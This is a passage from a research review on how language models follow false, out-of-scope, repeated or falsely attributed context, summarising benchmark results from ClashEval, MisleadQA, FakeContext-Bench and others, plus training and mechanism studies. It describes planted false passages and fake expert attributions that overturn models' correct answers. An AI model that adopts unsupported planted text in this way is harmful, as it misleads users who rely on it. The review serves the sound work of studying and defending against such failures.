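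Adding evidence to a claim didn't always raise GPT-5's score. For the subtlest claims, its average score was only 1.94 without evidence. It fell to 1.72 with the first draft of the evidence and rose to 3.57 after one round of revision.

The medical test seems to contradict this, since a false sentence with no source overturned 65.2% of correct answers on average, almost as many as the 69.5% for sentences attributed to a guideline or another medical authority. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Wan and colleagues asked models to judge the claim itself, which invites doubt, while Zhou and colleagues asked a different question and supplied the claim as background, which is how retrieved text usually reaches a model.

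The models also differed in how they responded to authority. At their higher reasoning settings, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost fewer correct answers when the false sentence was attributed than when it was not, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost more. When the false sentence came from a patient, the proprietary models lost 6% to 15% of their correct answers and the open models lost 23% to 43%, although instability probably inflates the figure for Qwen3.6-27B.

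### Why the scores cannot be ranked together

Combining these results into one ranking would be misleading, as GPT-4o's scores show. The wrong health pages lowered its accuracy by 13 points, while the false Reddit posts in the Duke study lowered it by more than 70. Unlike the Duke prompt, the health prompt put the text after the question and gave no worked examples. Anyone who compared GPT-4o's 64.5% on the health test with the 9.7% that Llama-3-8B scored with the Reddit posts would mistake a difference between tests for a difference between models.

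The required answer format can also affect how often a model endorses false answers. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that this rate fell by 17.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, when it had to end with a fixed answer line. That drop is larger than the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on FakeContext-Bench.

The scores also measure different things. The Reality Rate excludes responses that give neither of two answers, the medical test counts only questions that a model first got right, and the belief scale doesn't record answers. A model's rank can also depend on whether following the context counts as a failure. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), which studies models that override the sources they are given, found that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 was more faithful to those sources than GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet.

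### Size, training and reasoning

Comparisons within one test can still help separate the possible causes. The cleanest evidence on size comes from Alibaba's open Qwen3 series. Li and colleagues used the base versions, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The Reality Rate fell from 27.58% for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 24.12% for the one with 14 billion, while accuracy on a standard test of learning from examples rose from 44.85% to 72.25%.

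The researchers describe this as an overall trend in which larger models resist less. But the models with 4 billion and 8 billion weights scored almost the same (27.66% and 27.51%), so nearly all of the drop came with the last increase in size. A safer reading is that greater size didn't help within this range, which stops far short of the largest models.

Wan and colleagues make a similar claim about Qwen2.5, because the version with 72 billion parameters ended with higher belief scores than the one with 32 billion. But the larger model's scores were already higher before it saw any evidence, and the evidence changed them less.

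Training made a larger difference than size in these tests. Li and colleagues used Symbol Tuning, an existing method for making models better at learning from examples, to retrain the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model. Its Reality Rate dropped from 24.12% to 8.30%. In the health test, the wrong page misled Meditron3-8B on 31.9% of the questions it had answered correctly without a page, compared with 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model it was retrained from. Both models are open and the same size. Medical training did not always help, since Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the wrong page than the Qwen2.5-7B model it came from.

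Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably protect a model either. In the medical test, more reasoning reduced the share of correct answers that GPT-5.4 lost to a lone false sentence by 3.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's share by 2.7. It increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's share by 3.3 points and Flash-Lite's by 16.5, from 37.5% to 54.0%. With more reasoning, Flash-Lite also answered more of the original questions correctly (77.6%, up from 71.0%), so its two figures cover slightly different questions. That difference doesn't explain the whole increase, because losing every one of the extra answers would have raised its share only to about 43%.

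Like Flash-Lite, Qwen-turbo accepted a bare claim slightly less readily with reasoning switched on, but accepted a claim with revised evidence much more readily. Wan and colleagues suggest that reasoning models build on the premises they receive and favour a coherent account over checking those premises against what they learned in training. That fits Qwen-turbo and the Gemini models, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved.

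Little of the difference can therefore be credited to whether a model is open or proprietary. Three of the four comparisons tested leading proprietary models against open models with at most 72 billion weights, and the open models in the two medical tests had at most 27 billion. FakeContext-Bench is the exception because it included Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which were among the strongest open models of 2026. Their Reality Rates were within 8 points of each other, while those of the two proprietary models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were more than 41 points apart. Knowing that both were proprietary would not have helped predict which one would follow the false rule.

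## What makes a false passage succeed?

A false passage is most likely to change a model's correct answer when the passage's claim is believable, the model had low confidence in its answer, and nothing else in the prompt contradicts the claim. The change is also more likely if the false passage comes before a true one or if other passages repeat the claim, although neither position nor repetition makes a claim more likely to be true.

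### How far the claim is from the truth

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered true documents to varying degrees, from small errors to absurdities, and recorded how often six models of that year still followed them. They used GPT-4o to write nearly 1,300 questions from web pages about drug doses, news and Olympic records, and from the years, names and places in Wikipedia articles. Each question came with an excerpt that answered it.

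The researchers multiplied the true doses, records and news figures by ten factors between 0.1 and 10. For a drug with a maximum daily dose of 30 mg, the altered documents would give doses from 3 mg to 300 mg, the closest being 24 mg and 36 mg. The researchers moved years by up to a century in steps of 20 years. They made slight, significant or comical changes to names and places, so that Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

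The further a false value lay from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. This tracked the truth only indirectly, because a model can compare a claim only with what it learned in training. Models might also be less likely to adopt a correct but surprising figure, such as an Olympic record broken by an unusual margin. The small errors they adopted most often are also the hardest for a reader to notice. For example, someone who would question a dose of 300 mg might well accept 36 mg.

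The table shows what the models did when either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Model right, document wrong: kept its answer | Model right, document wrong: gave the document's answer | Model right, document wrong: gave neither | Model wrong, document right: gave the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
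| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Without documents, Claude Opus and GPT-4o were about equally accurate (46.3% and 46.7%), and they were equally good at using a right document to correct a wrong answer. But GPT-4o adopted the false answer about twice as often. A model can therefore make good use of true documents without following false ones as readily as GPT-4o did. Llama-3-8B also adopted the false answer less often than GPT-4o, but it kept fewer of its right answers, so this wasn't a sign of better judgment. On about a quarter of these questions, it gave an answer that was neither the right one nor the false one.

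GPT-4o kept 32.7% of its right answers, about half the share implied by the Duke scores on ClashEval questions. The difference may be partly because the Duke scoring was more generous.

How researchers produce a false text also seems to matter. According to Wu and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models relied much more on what they had learned in training than on a passage that replaced the true fact with a similar but incorrect one. Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models could readily follow text that contradicted what they had learned in training, provided it was coherent and convincing. A language model can write a coherent false passage in seconds, so coherence is weak evidence of truth.

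### How sure the model was

ClashEval's other main finding concerns confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that it writes. Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence by averaging these probabilities over the answer it gave without a document. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, the models whose probabilities were available.

The more confident a model was in its first answer, the less often it followed the document. For every 10-point rise in confidence, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. A model that was 90% confident would follow the document 4 to 18 points less often than one that was 50% confident. Even the largest effect would leave many confident answers open to change.

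High confidence doesn't mean that an answer is right, as the averages in the same paper show. Without a document, Llama-3-8B answered only 23% of the questions correctly, with an average confidence of 73%, and GPT-4o answered 47% correctly, with an average confidence of 68%. GPT-4o was also more confident about years than about Olympic records, though it was less accurate on them. Its average confidence was 77% on questions about years, of which it answered 54% correctly, and 50% on questions about Olympic records, of which it answered 63% correctly.

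A model that is confident in a wrong answer is therefore also less likely to correct it when given a true document. Even so, a simple correction rule that Wu and colleagues based on confidence improved accuracy in their test.

*LLMInertia* reports a related pattern, in which models adhered less to the evidence in their prompts as the associations they had learned in training grew stronger, whether because the training data repeated them more often or because the training was more intensive. This suggests that familiarity helps protect a famous fact against contrary text, and it might protect a popular misconception too.

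### True, but about something else

A true passage about the wrong year, place or subject can also mislead a model. Wang and colleagues call such passages out-of-scope and compare them with false ones in *MisleadQA*, their October 2026 dataset.

It has 959 multiple-choice questions. About two-fifths concern minimum wages in American states, and the rest come from two existing datasets, one on facts that change with time or place and one on different things that share a name. One question asks for the basic minimum wage in Nebraska on 1 January 1997. The right answer is $4.25. The researchers wrote three short passages for this question:

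- The true passage gives Nebraska's wage on 1 January 1997 as $4.25.
- The false passage is identical, except that it gives the wage as $5.15.
- The out-of-scope passage gives the wage on 1 January 1998 as $5.15, which is correct for that date.

A model chooses among four wages and "Insufficient information". The false and out-of-scope passages both support the same wrong answer, $5.15, so any difference in their effects can't come from one wrong answer being more tempting. Six annotators checked the quality of a sample of 150 questions, two to each question, and both reviewers approved all but one.

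Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The results below cover only the questions each model answered correctly without a passage, which numbered between 388 and 512 per model. The figures are percentages averaged over the six models. The rows with two passages also leave out the questions, under 1%, that a model got wrong when given only the true passage.

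| Passages, in order | Right answer | Wrong answer the passage supports | "Insufficient information" | Another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| False | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| True, out-of-scope | 99.4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Out-of-scope, true | 98.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| True, false | 95.2 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| False, true | 58.9 | 38.1 | 2.7 | 0.3 |

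The false passages changed three-quarters of the right answers, though most were only a sentence or two long with a single value replaced. A false claim therefore doesn't need much supporting detail to change these models' answers.

The out-of-scope passage was less effective, but it still misled the models on an average of 29.3% of the questions. OLMo-2-13B raised that average considerably by switching its answer on 72.8% of its questions, while the other five models switched theirs on between 16.4% and 26.1%. These passages contain no factual errors, so removing false documents from a collection wouldn't prevent this kind of mistake.

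The type of mismatch seemed to matter a great deal. The most misleading passages were about something else with the same name. For example, there is an Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio, with a 2010 population of 2,091, and another in Coshocton County with 790 people. These out-of-scope passages changed 73.6% of right answers. Passages about the wrong place changed only 7.6% of right answers to questions from the dataset on place and time. But the questions also came from different sources, so the type of mismatch may not fully explain the difference.

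Some of the answers that counted as known were probably lucky guesses among the four substantive options. The researchers checked this on 200 questions by changing the order of the options and keeping only the questions that a model answered correctly in three different orders. About 62% of the originally correct answers passed. On those questions, the false passage succeeded 57.9% of the time and the out-of-scope one 17.6%, compared with 71.1% and 27.7% for all the answers in the sample that had counted as known. This fits ClashEval's finding that less certain answers are easier to displace. But guessing doesn't fully explain the effect, because the false passage still changed more than half of the more stable answers.

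### Does the model notice the mismatch?

The models may have made the out-of-scope errors because they didn't notice the wrong date or place. Wang and colleagues tested this by asking them, in a separate request, whether each passage applied to the question. They told the models to ignore whether the passage was true.

The models correctly rejected only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages, even though each passage stated its date, place or subject outright. Gemma-3-12B rejected 194 of 200, while Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 65. Larger models didn't always reject more, since Qwen3-32B rejected 91 and the smaller Qwen3-14B rejected 179.

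Models make many of the errors because they fail to notice that a passage is out of scope. When a model judged an out-of-scope passage applicable, it chose the passage's wrong answer 66.1% of the time, on average. When it correctly judged that the passage didn't apply, it still chose that answer 20.3% of the time. Gemma-3-12B made this mistake on 13 of 99 questions.

A model may be able to compare two dates when asked but not do so while answering. The experiment can't confirm this, because the models judged and answered in separate requests. The researchers also switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models and allowed only a single letter as an answer. A model that could first write out the dates in the question and the passage might do better.

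### When a true passage is there too

Adding the true passage almost eliminated the out-of-scope errors, which fell to 0.9% on average over both orders. A statement about 1998 doesn't conflict with one about 1997, so a model can accept both and answer from the one that matches the question.

A false passage creates a harder problem when it contradicts the true one. In the Nebraska example, the two passages are identical except for the wage, and neither names a source, so a model can only use its own knowledge to tell which is right. All the models had answered these questions correctly with no passage, so they had some relevant knowledge, and the true passage agreed with it. Errors fell from 75.4% to an average of 21.0%, but the order of the passages had a large effect. The models gave the false answer 3.9% of the time when the true passage came first and 38.1% when the false one did.

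The effect appeared in all six models and was largest in Qwen3-14B, which went from 0.4% to 51.5%. The order of two passages is no evidence of which is true, yet here it changed more answers than switching between any two models did. A similar effect appeared with full web pages in the health test, where GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate when the wrong page came first.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the models favoured the first passage because it was first or because it was closest to the question. Their prompt put the question and options above the passages, so the first passage was always the closest. If the question came at the end, the two explanations would predict opposite results.

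In related earlier work, Xie and colleagues found that models were strongly biased towards their existing answer when some of the evidence in the prompt agreed with it, even if other evidence contradicted it. They call this confirmation bias. In *MisleadQA* the bias would help, because the models' existing answers were right. If a model started with a wrong answer, a single passage that agreed with it could make the error harder to correct.

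Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told the models to use only passages that applied to the exact question, not to correct those passages from outside knowledge, and to choose "Insufficient information" if the applicable evidence was missing or contradictory. The table compares the results with those from the original prompt, in percentages.

| Passages | Prompt | Right answer | Wrong answer the passage supports | "Insufficient information" |
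|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | Original | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| Out-of-scope | Stricter | 7.0 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| False | Original | 17.9 | 75.4 | 6.4 |
| False | Stricter | 13.9 | 69.4 | 13.2 |
| True and false, both orders | Original | 77.1 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| True and false, both orders | Stricter | 42.3 | 12.6 | 44.5 |

The stricter prompt roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, but mostly because the models stopped answering. For each wrong answer it prevented, it also removed about three and a half right ones. This was partly intended, since the prompt told the models not to answer when a passage didn't apply. The tradeoff could be worthwhile where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, but reporting only the drop in errors would make the prompt look far better than it was.

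The instruction helped little when the models saw only a false passage, and it could hardly have helped more, because it told them to answer from the passage and not to correct it. Even when they saw only the true passage, accuracy across all 959 questions fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

### Which passages get used when there are several

Real systems usually supply more than two passages. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open and proprietary models on 5,781 examples in which passages disagreed. Some examples had one right answer, which the model had to find. In others, every passage was legitimate and the model had to write a summary that covered them all. These summaries are a good test of whether a passage's position affects how much the model uses it, because there is no reason to favour one passage.

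The researchers used the Shapley value, a method from game theory, to measure how much each passage contributed to a summary. They gave a small separate model different combinations of the passages and recorded the probability it assigned to the summary each time. A passage's contribution is the average increase in that probability when the passage is added. The table gives the first passage's share of the contributions to summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, before and after the researchers shuffled the passages. The even share is an estimate based on the average number of passages in each task.

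| Why the passages differ | Even share | First passage, original order | First passage, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| They describe different people or things with the same name | 34% | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| They give different levels of detail | 19% | 38.4% | 35.3% |
| They take opposing views | 22% | 35.0% | 47.4% |

After shuffling, whichever passage came first still contributed much more than an even share. Shuffling should have removed most of that advantage if the first passages had simply been better. Yang and colleagues found a preference for earlier passages in all seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

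The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern because a language model computed them, and that model might itself favour early text. The researchers repeated the calculation with two other models and got nearly the same ranking of the tested models. They also asked two people to rate how much each passage had contributed. The model's scores agreed with their ratings about as well as the two people agreed with each other, but that agreement was only moderate.

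The same study included a task with false scientific and factual claims, which is closer to the problem of over-reliance. One question is whether the diabetes drug metformin can reduce established lung scarring in mice. One passage correctly reports that it speeds recovery, while two false ones, written in the style of research findings, say that it doesn't help. The right answer is yes, so a model that follows the majority of passages will be wrong.

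GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on this task, at 61.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 54.6%. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 51.4%, well above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B came last with 27.5%. Even strong models from 2025 often failed to pick out the true account when false passages appeared beside it. However, these scores don't measure over-reliance directly, because they include questions that a model might have got wrong with no passages at all.

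### Repeating the same evidence

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models respond differently to independent findings than to repetitions of one source, such as a press release rewritten by ten websites. The test used 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from web searches.

For 200 of these questions, Naphade first recorded the model's answer without documents, then gave the model up to ten documents that all supported the opposite answer. In separate versions of the test, the documents came from different web pages or were all paraphrases of a single document. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the models changed their answers and the average number of documents it took when they did.

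| Model | Changed with different documents | Changed with paraphrases | Documents needed, different | Documents needed, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 | 1.34 | 1.95 |

All four models changed their answers more often with the paraphrases, although a paraphrase adds no new evidence. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect in psychology, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly. However, different sources were more persuasive when there were only one or two documents, and repetition gained its advantage as the number of documents grew.

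The dataset has only four or five documents on each side of an average question, but a tester can use a language model to generate any number of paraphrases. If the models received more paraphrases than different documents, the paraphrases may have had the advantage partly because there were more of them. It is therefore safer to conclude that the models gave repeated evidence much more weight than it deserved than that repetition is generally more persuasive than independent support.

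The questions also have no agreed answers, so a changed answer isn't necessarily an error. The models may have had little confidence in their original answers. Repetition might have less effect when a question has a well-established answer.

When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side, the opposing evidence made the models change their answers less often and weakened the effect of repetition. In this setup, different documents influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but some of the smaller models still responded more to the paraphrases. Llama-3.1-70B was also 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the document supporting that answer came first. This position effect is much smaller than the 34-point difference in *MisleadQA*, perhaps because Naphade's documents were ordinary web text with different arguments, while the *MisleadQA*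 passages were often identical except for one value.

More documents can help a model resist a false passage if they don't all repeat the error. Wu and colleagues added four documents to each ClashEval prompt, chosen for their similarity to the question. GPT-4o then gave up a right answer for the false one 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. Claude Opus improved less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and it also became less likely to use a right document to correct a wrong answer, doing so 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

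The evidence on model size is mixed. Naphade tested ten Llama and Qwen models on 100 disputed questions and found that the larger ones generally changed their answers less when given documents, though the results varied a lot. In *MisleadQA*, the false passage misled Qwen3-8B on 63.7% of the questions it knew, Qwen3-14B on 70.9% and Qwen3-32B on 85.4%. Both results could be right, since Naphade measured shifts of opinion and *MisleadQA* measured factual errors, but neither supports a general rule that larger models resist false text better.

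Models are also unreliable at identifying which document mattered to their answer. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model identified the right document on only 26% of the questions.

### Naming a source

Models can also give a false claim more weight because of the person or organisation it is attributed to. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) isolated this effect by giving models no passage, only a multiple-choice question with one added sentence, such as "A subject expert chose option X", where X was wrong. The sentence offered no argument or evidence.

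The researchers used 1,000 questions in each of five languages. The English questions came from MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge, and the Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu questions came from the related IndicMMLU-Pro. They switched off extended reasoning where they could. The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that changed to the wrong option named in the sentence. That option was the same whichever source the sentence mentioned.

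| Model | Expert | Majority of people | Another AI assistant | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 |

Mentioning an expert was the most effective for every model. Across all four models, it changed 41.1% of correct answers, compared with 12.5% for mentioning the majority. Only Qwen3-32B followed the student almost as often as the expert, even though the English sentence said that the student had "guessed". The other sentences used "chose", so the student's results are hard to compare with theirs.

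Following the expert could be reasonable, since the models answered only 49.2% of the questions correctly with the neutral prompt, and a real subject expert might well do better. When the sentence said that an expert had chosen the right option, accuracy rose to 84.9%. But anyone can write "a subject expert" in a document. The label is useful evidence only if the expert exists and gave that answer, and the models had no way to check either.

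Small differences in the table call for some caution. Ravikiran and Vohra didn't calculate how often a model would switch to the same wrong option after a neutral sentence, so some of the lower figures may reflect ordinary instability. The margins of error are also about three times as wide as is normal for 5,000 questions. Neither problem is large enough to explain the gap between the expert and the majority.

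Authority mattered much less in the medical test described earlier, perhaps because the false sentences there already gave the model a medical reason to change its answer. When a prompt contains just a claim about who chose an option, only the source can make that claim persuasive.

Ravikiran and Vohra also replaced the named source with one described as "correct N% of the time", where N was 20, 50 or 90. A model that used this information sensibly would follow the 90% source far more often than the 20% one.

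| Model | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |

Gemma-4-31B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded this way. Qwen3-32B followed all three sources about equally often, regardless of their stated reliability. It gave up more than a quarter of its correct answers for a source that the prompt described as wrong four times out of five. GPT-5.4 also responded little to stated reliability, but it rarely followed any of the sources. It would therefore resist a false claim of 90% reliability better than Gemma would, but benefit less from a source that really was right 90% of the time.

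## Why do models give context so much weight?

Researchers offer two kinds of explanation for why models follow context. The first is that training may teach models to take answers from the prompt but seldom to reject them. The second concerns the computation inside a model, which combines an answer copied from the context with one recalled from the weights. Experiments support parts of both. Changing the training data changes how much a model relies on context, though not always in the expected direction. Changing a model's internal states can switch its answer, but this doesn't show why the model favoured the context.

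### What training rewards

Developers usually train a model in at least two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with good responses.

Pretraining rewards a model for using whatever came earlier in a text. If Richard Daley appears as mayor of Chicago early in an article, "Chicago" is a good guess the next time his city comes up. The same habit helps the model predict an article that wrongly places him in Philadelphia, because the error will probably recur. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that training rewards likely text, so attention, the part of a model that draws on earlier words, learns to cover everything in the prompt but not to tell good evidence from bad. The argument is reasonable, but they don't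 test it by training models differently.

*How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models learned to balance context and internal knowledge only when documents repeated information, documents contradicted themselves to a moderate degree, and some facts appeared much more often than others. All three features are usually considered flaws in training data. They may help because repetition makes copying from context useful, contradictions make copying fail sometimes, and uneven coverage leaves the model with some facts it has learned well and others it has to look up. The paper also reports the same pattern in real pretraining. This is the most direct evidence that pretraining data affects the balance, and it suggests that very clean training text could make models worse at choosing between context and internal knowledge.

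The usual explanation is that instruction tuning includes many examples that reward an answer found in a supplied passage, and very few with a false passage that the model should reject. Several results fit this explanation. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models tuned on examples with context relied more on the supplied text and less on their internal knowledge. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) reports that tuning the open model Vicuna-7B on tasks that require the context made its answers more faithful to that context but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%. Part of the gain in faithfulness came from learning the test format. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports that most of the 27 models it tested, from three families, relied more on claims in documents than on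 claims by users, and that training after pretraining strengthened this preference.

Two other studies found the opposite. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, observed that reliance on context rose and then fell during instruction tuning. The fall began early, while the models' scores on standard tests were still improving. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from text the user supplied.

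*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), an earlier version of the second study, suggests a reason. Suppose a tuning example asks for the capital of France and supplies a passage that names Paris. The model learned that answer in pretraining, so it can give the rewarded response without using the passage. Enough examples whose answers the model already knows could teach it to give passages less weight.

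The two sets of results can both be right, because tuning on questions the model can answer only from the passage should increase reliance on context, while tuning on questions it can already answer should reduce it. The studies also measure how much reliance changes during tuning, so a model could become less reliant on context and still follow most false passages, as the models in the Duke study did. But the results do show that instruction tuning does not always make over-reliance worse.

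### Does it matter that models rarely see context they should reject?

Li and colleagues tested how training affects models' tendency to follow the false rules in FakeContext-Bench. They applied both Symbol Tuning and an existing method, MetaICL, to four open models. Symbol Tuning, which made Qwen3-14B much worse, replaces meaningful labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples to work out the task. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks, each with worked examples. In both methods, following the examples is always correct.

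Each cell in the table gives the percentage of responses with the real answer, followed by the percentage with the false rule's answer.

| Model | Before retraining | After MetaICL | After Symbol Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.6 / 53.9 | 20.3 / 68.3 | 21.9 / 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.1 / 60.7 | 21.3 / 66.5 | 8.1 / 74.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.3 / 60.7 | 19.5 / 67.9 | 6.9 / 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.7 / 68.5 | 3.1 / 70.3 | 17.5 / 69.1 |

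Symbol Tuning and MetaICL both increased the share of false-rule answers in all four models, but they didn't always reduce the share of real answers. Symbol Tuning cut that share by about two-thirds in the two larger Qwen models. MetaICL changed it by less than two points in the Qwen models, where most of the extra false-rule answers replaced responses that had matched neither answer. In Llama, MetaICL sharply reduced real answers but raised false-rule answers by less than two points, which looks more like a general loss of accuracy than greater reliance on the examples.

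A third method, Li and colleagues' own, gives a cleaner comparison. It mixes training examples in which the demonstrated rule applies with examples in which it doesn't. After this training, Qwen3-8B gave the real answer 28.9% of the time and the false rule's answer 56.1% of the time. When the researchers trained it for the same number of steps using only examples in which the rule applies, it gave the real answer 15.1% of the time and the false rule's answer 72.3% of the time, both worse than before any retraining. Training only on context the model should follow therefore made it follow false context more often, and including examples of context it should reject reversed the effect.

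This is good evidence that rejection examples matter, but they may not teach a model to recognise falsehood. In one training example, the prompt describes a private rule that adds one to every letter count, explains that the rule hasn't replaced ordinary counting, and asks for an ordinary count. The model can use that explanation to choose the right rule without judging whether any claim is true, but a false web page comes with no such explanation.

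### How a model arrives at two answers

A language model turns each word or part of a word into a vector and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer adds to the vector at every position in two steps. First, attention adds information from earlier positions. Then a feed-forward network, also called an MLP, adds information that depends only on the vector at that position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every word it could write next, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities.

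Attention lets a model copy text from its context. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head scores how well each earlier position matches the current one and takes more information from the better matches. A position's weight grows exponentially with its score, so a score 2 points higher gives about 7.4 times as much weight (e² ≈ 7.4).

Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", followed by the question "What is the capital of Australia?" An attention head can match "the capital of Australia" in the question with the same phrase in the passage and raise the score for "Sydney". The match would have been about as good if the passage had named Canberra. Mohsin and colleagues point out that attention has no built-in way to give misinformation less weight.

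The competing answer comes from the model's weights. The training text mentioned Australia, its capital and Canberra together many times, so the question alone raises the score for "Canberra". Researchers often locate such associations in the feed-forward networks, but attention probably helps with recall too. Augenstein reports that her group could remove most of the feed-forward neurons it studied with little change in the model's predictions, and suggests that attention weights may also hold knowledge.

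### When the context wins

Mohsin and colleagues describe the outcome as a weighted sum of two scores for each possible answer, one from memory and one from context. The difference between the totals for the remembered answer and the passage's answer is the margin:

margin = w × memory preference − (1 − w) × context preference

The memory preference is the memory score of the remembered answer minus that of the passage's answer. The context preference is the context score of the passage's answer minus that of the remembered answer. The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust given to memory. The model gives the remembered answer if the margin is positive and the passage's answer if it is negative.

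The figures below are hypothetical. In the first row, the scores from memory are 9 for Canberra and 5 for Sydney, a preference of 4 for Canberra. The scores from the false passage are 12 for Sydney and 6 for Canberra, a preference of 6 for Sydney.

| Case | Memory preference | Context preference | w | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One false passage | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | −1 | Sydney |
| The same passage, but a better-learned fact | 8 | 6 | 0.5 | +1 | Canberra |
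| The better-learned fact, but stronger false context | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | −1 | Sydney |
| The first case, with a prompt that favours memory | 4 | 6 | 0.7 | +1 | Canberra |

If these were the only two possible answers, a margin of −1 would give Sydney a probability of about 73%. The model's memory would still favor Canberra, but the passage would outweigh it. This explains how a model can give a wrong answer while retaining the right one. It also explains ClashEval's finding that confident answers are harder to change, and why a warning in the prompt can help without adding facts.

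The formula is better as a summary than as a description of how the model works. Mohsin and colleagues propose estimating the context score by running the model with the passage in its prompt, but memory also affects that run, so the score mixes the two sources and nobody can read w directly from the model. Their printed formula for the margin also adds the two preferences, although their rule for choosing an answer requires subtracting one from the other, as above.

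Models don't always give a longer context more weight. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when the context conflicted with internal knowledge, models built for long prompts relied more on that knowledge as the context grew longer. One likely reason is that a relevant sentence is harder to find among thousands of others. Adding passages that repeat a false claim and adding unrelated text can therefore have opposite effects on how much a model relies on the context.

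### Changing the answer from inside the model

Researchers can test this account by altering the internal states of an open model and checking whether its answer changes. This test gives stronger evidence than finding that a part of the model is active when the model follows the context, because that part might not affect the answer.

In an early experiment, published as *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin and colleagues removed attention heads. They identified some heads that mainly recall facts from memory and others that mainly bring in information from the context, though neither kind did only one job, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Removing heads of one kind should therefore make the model favour the other source.

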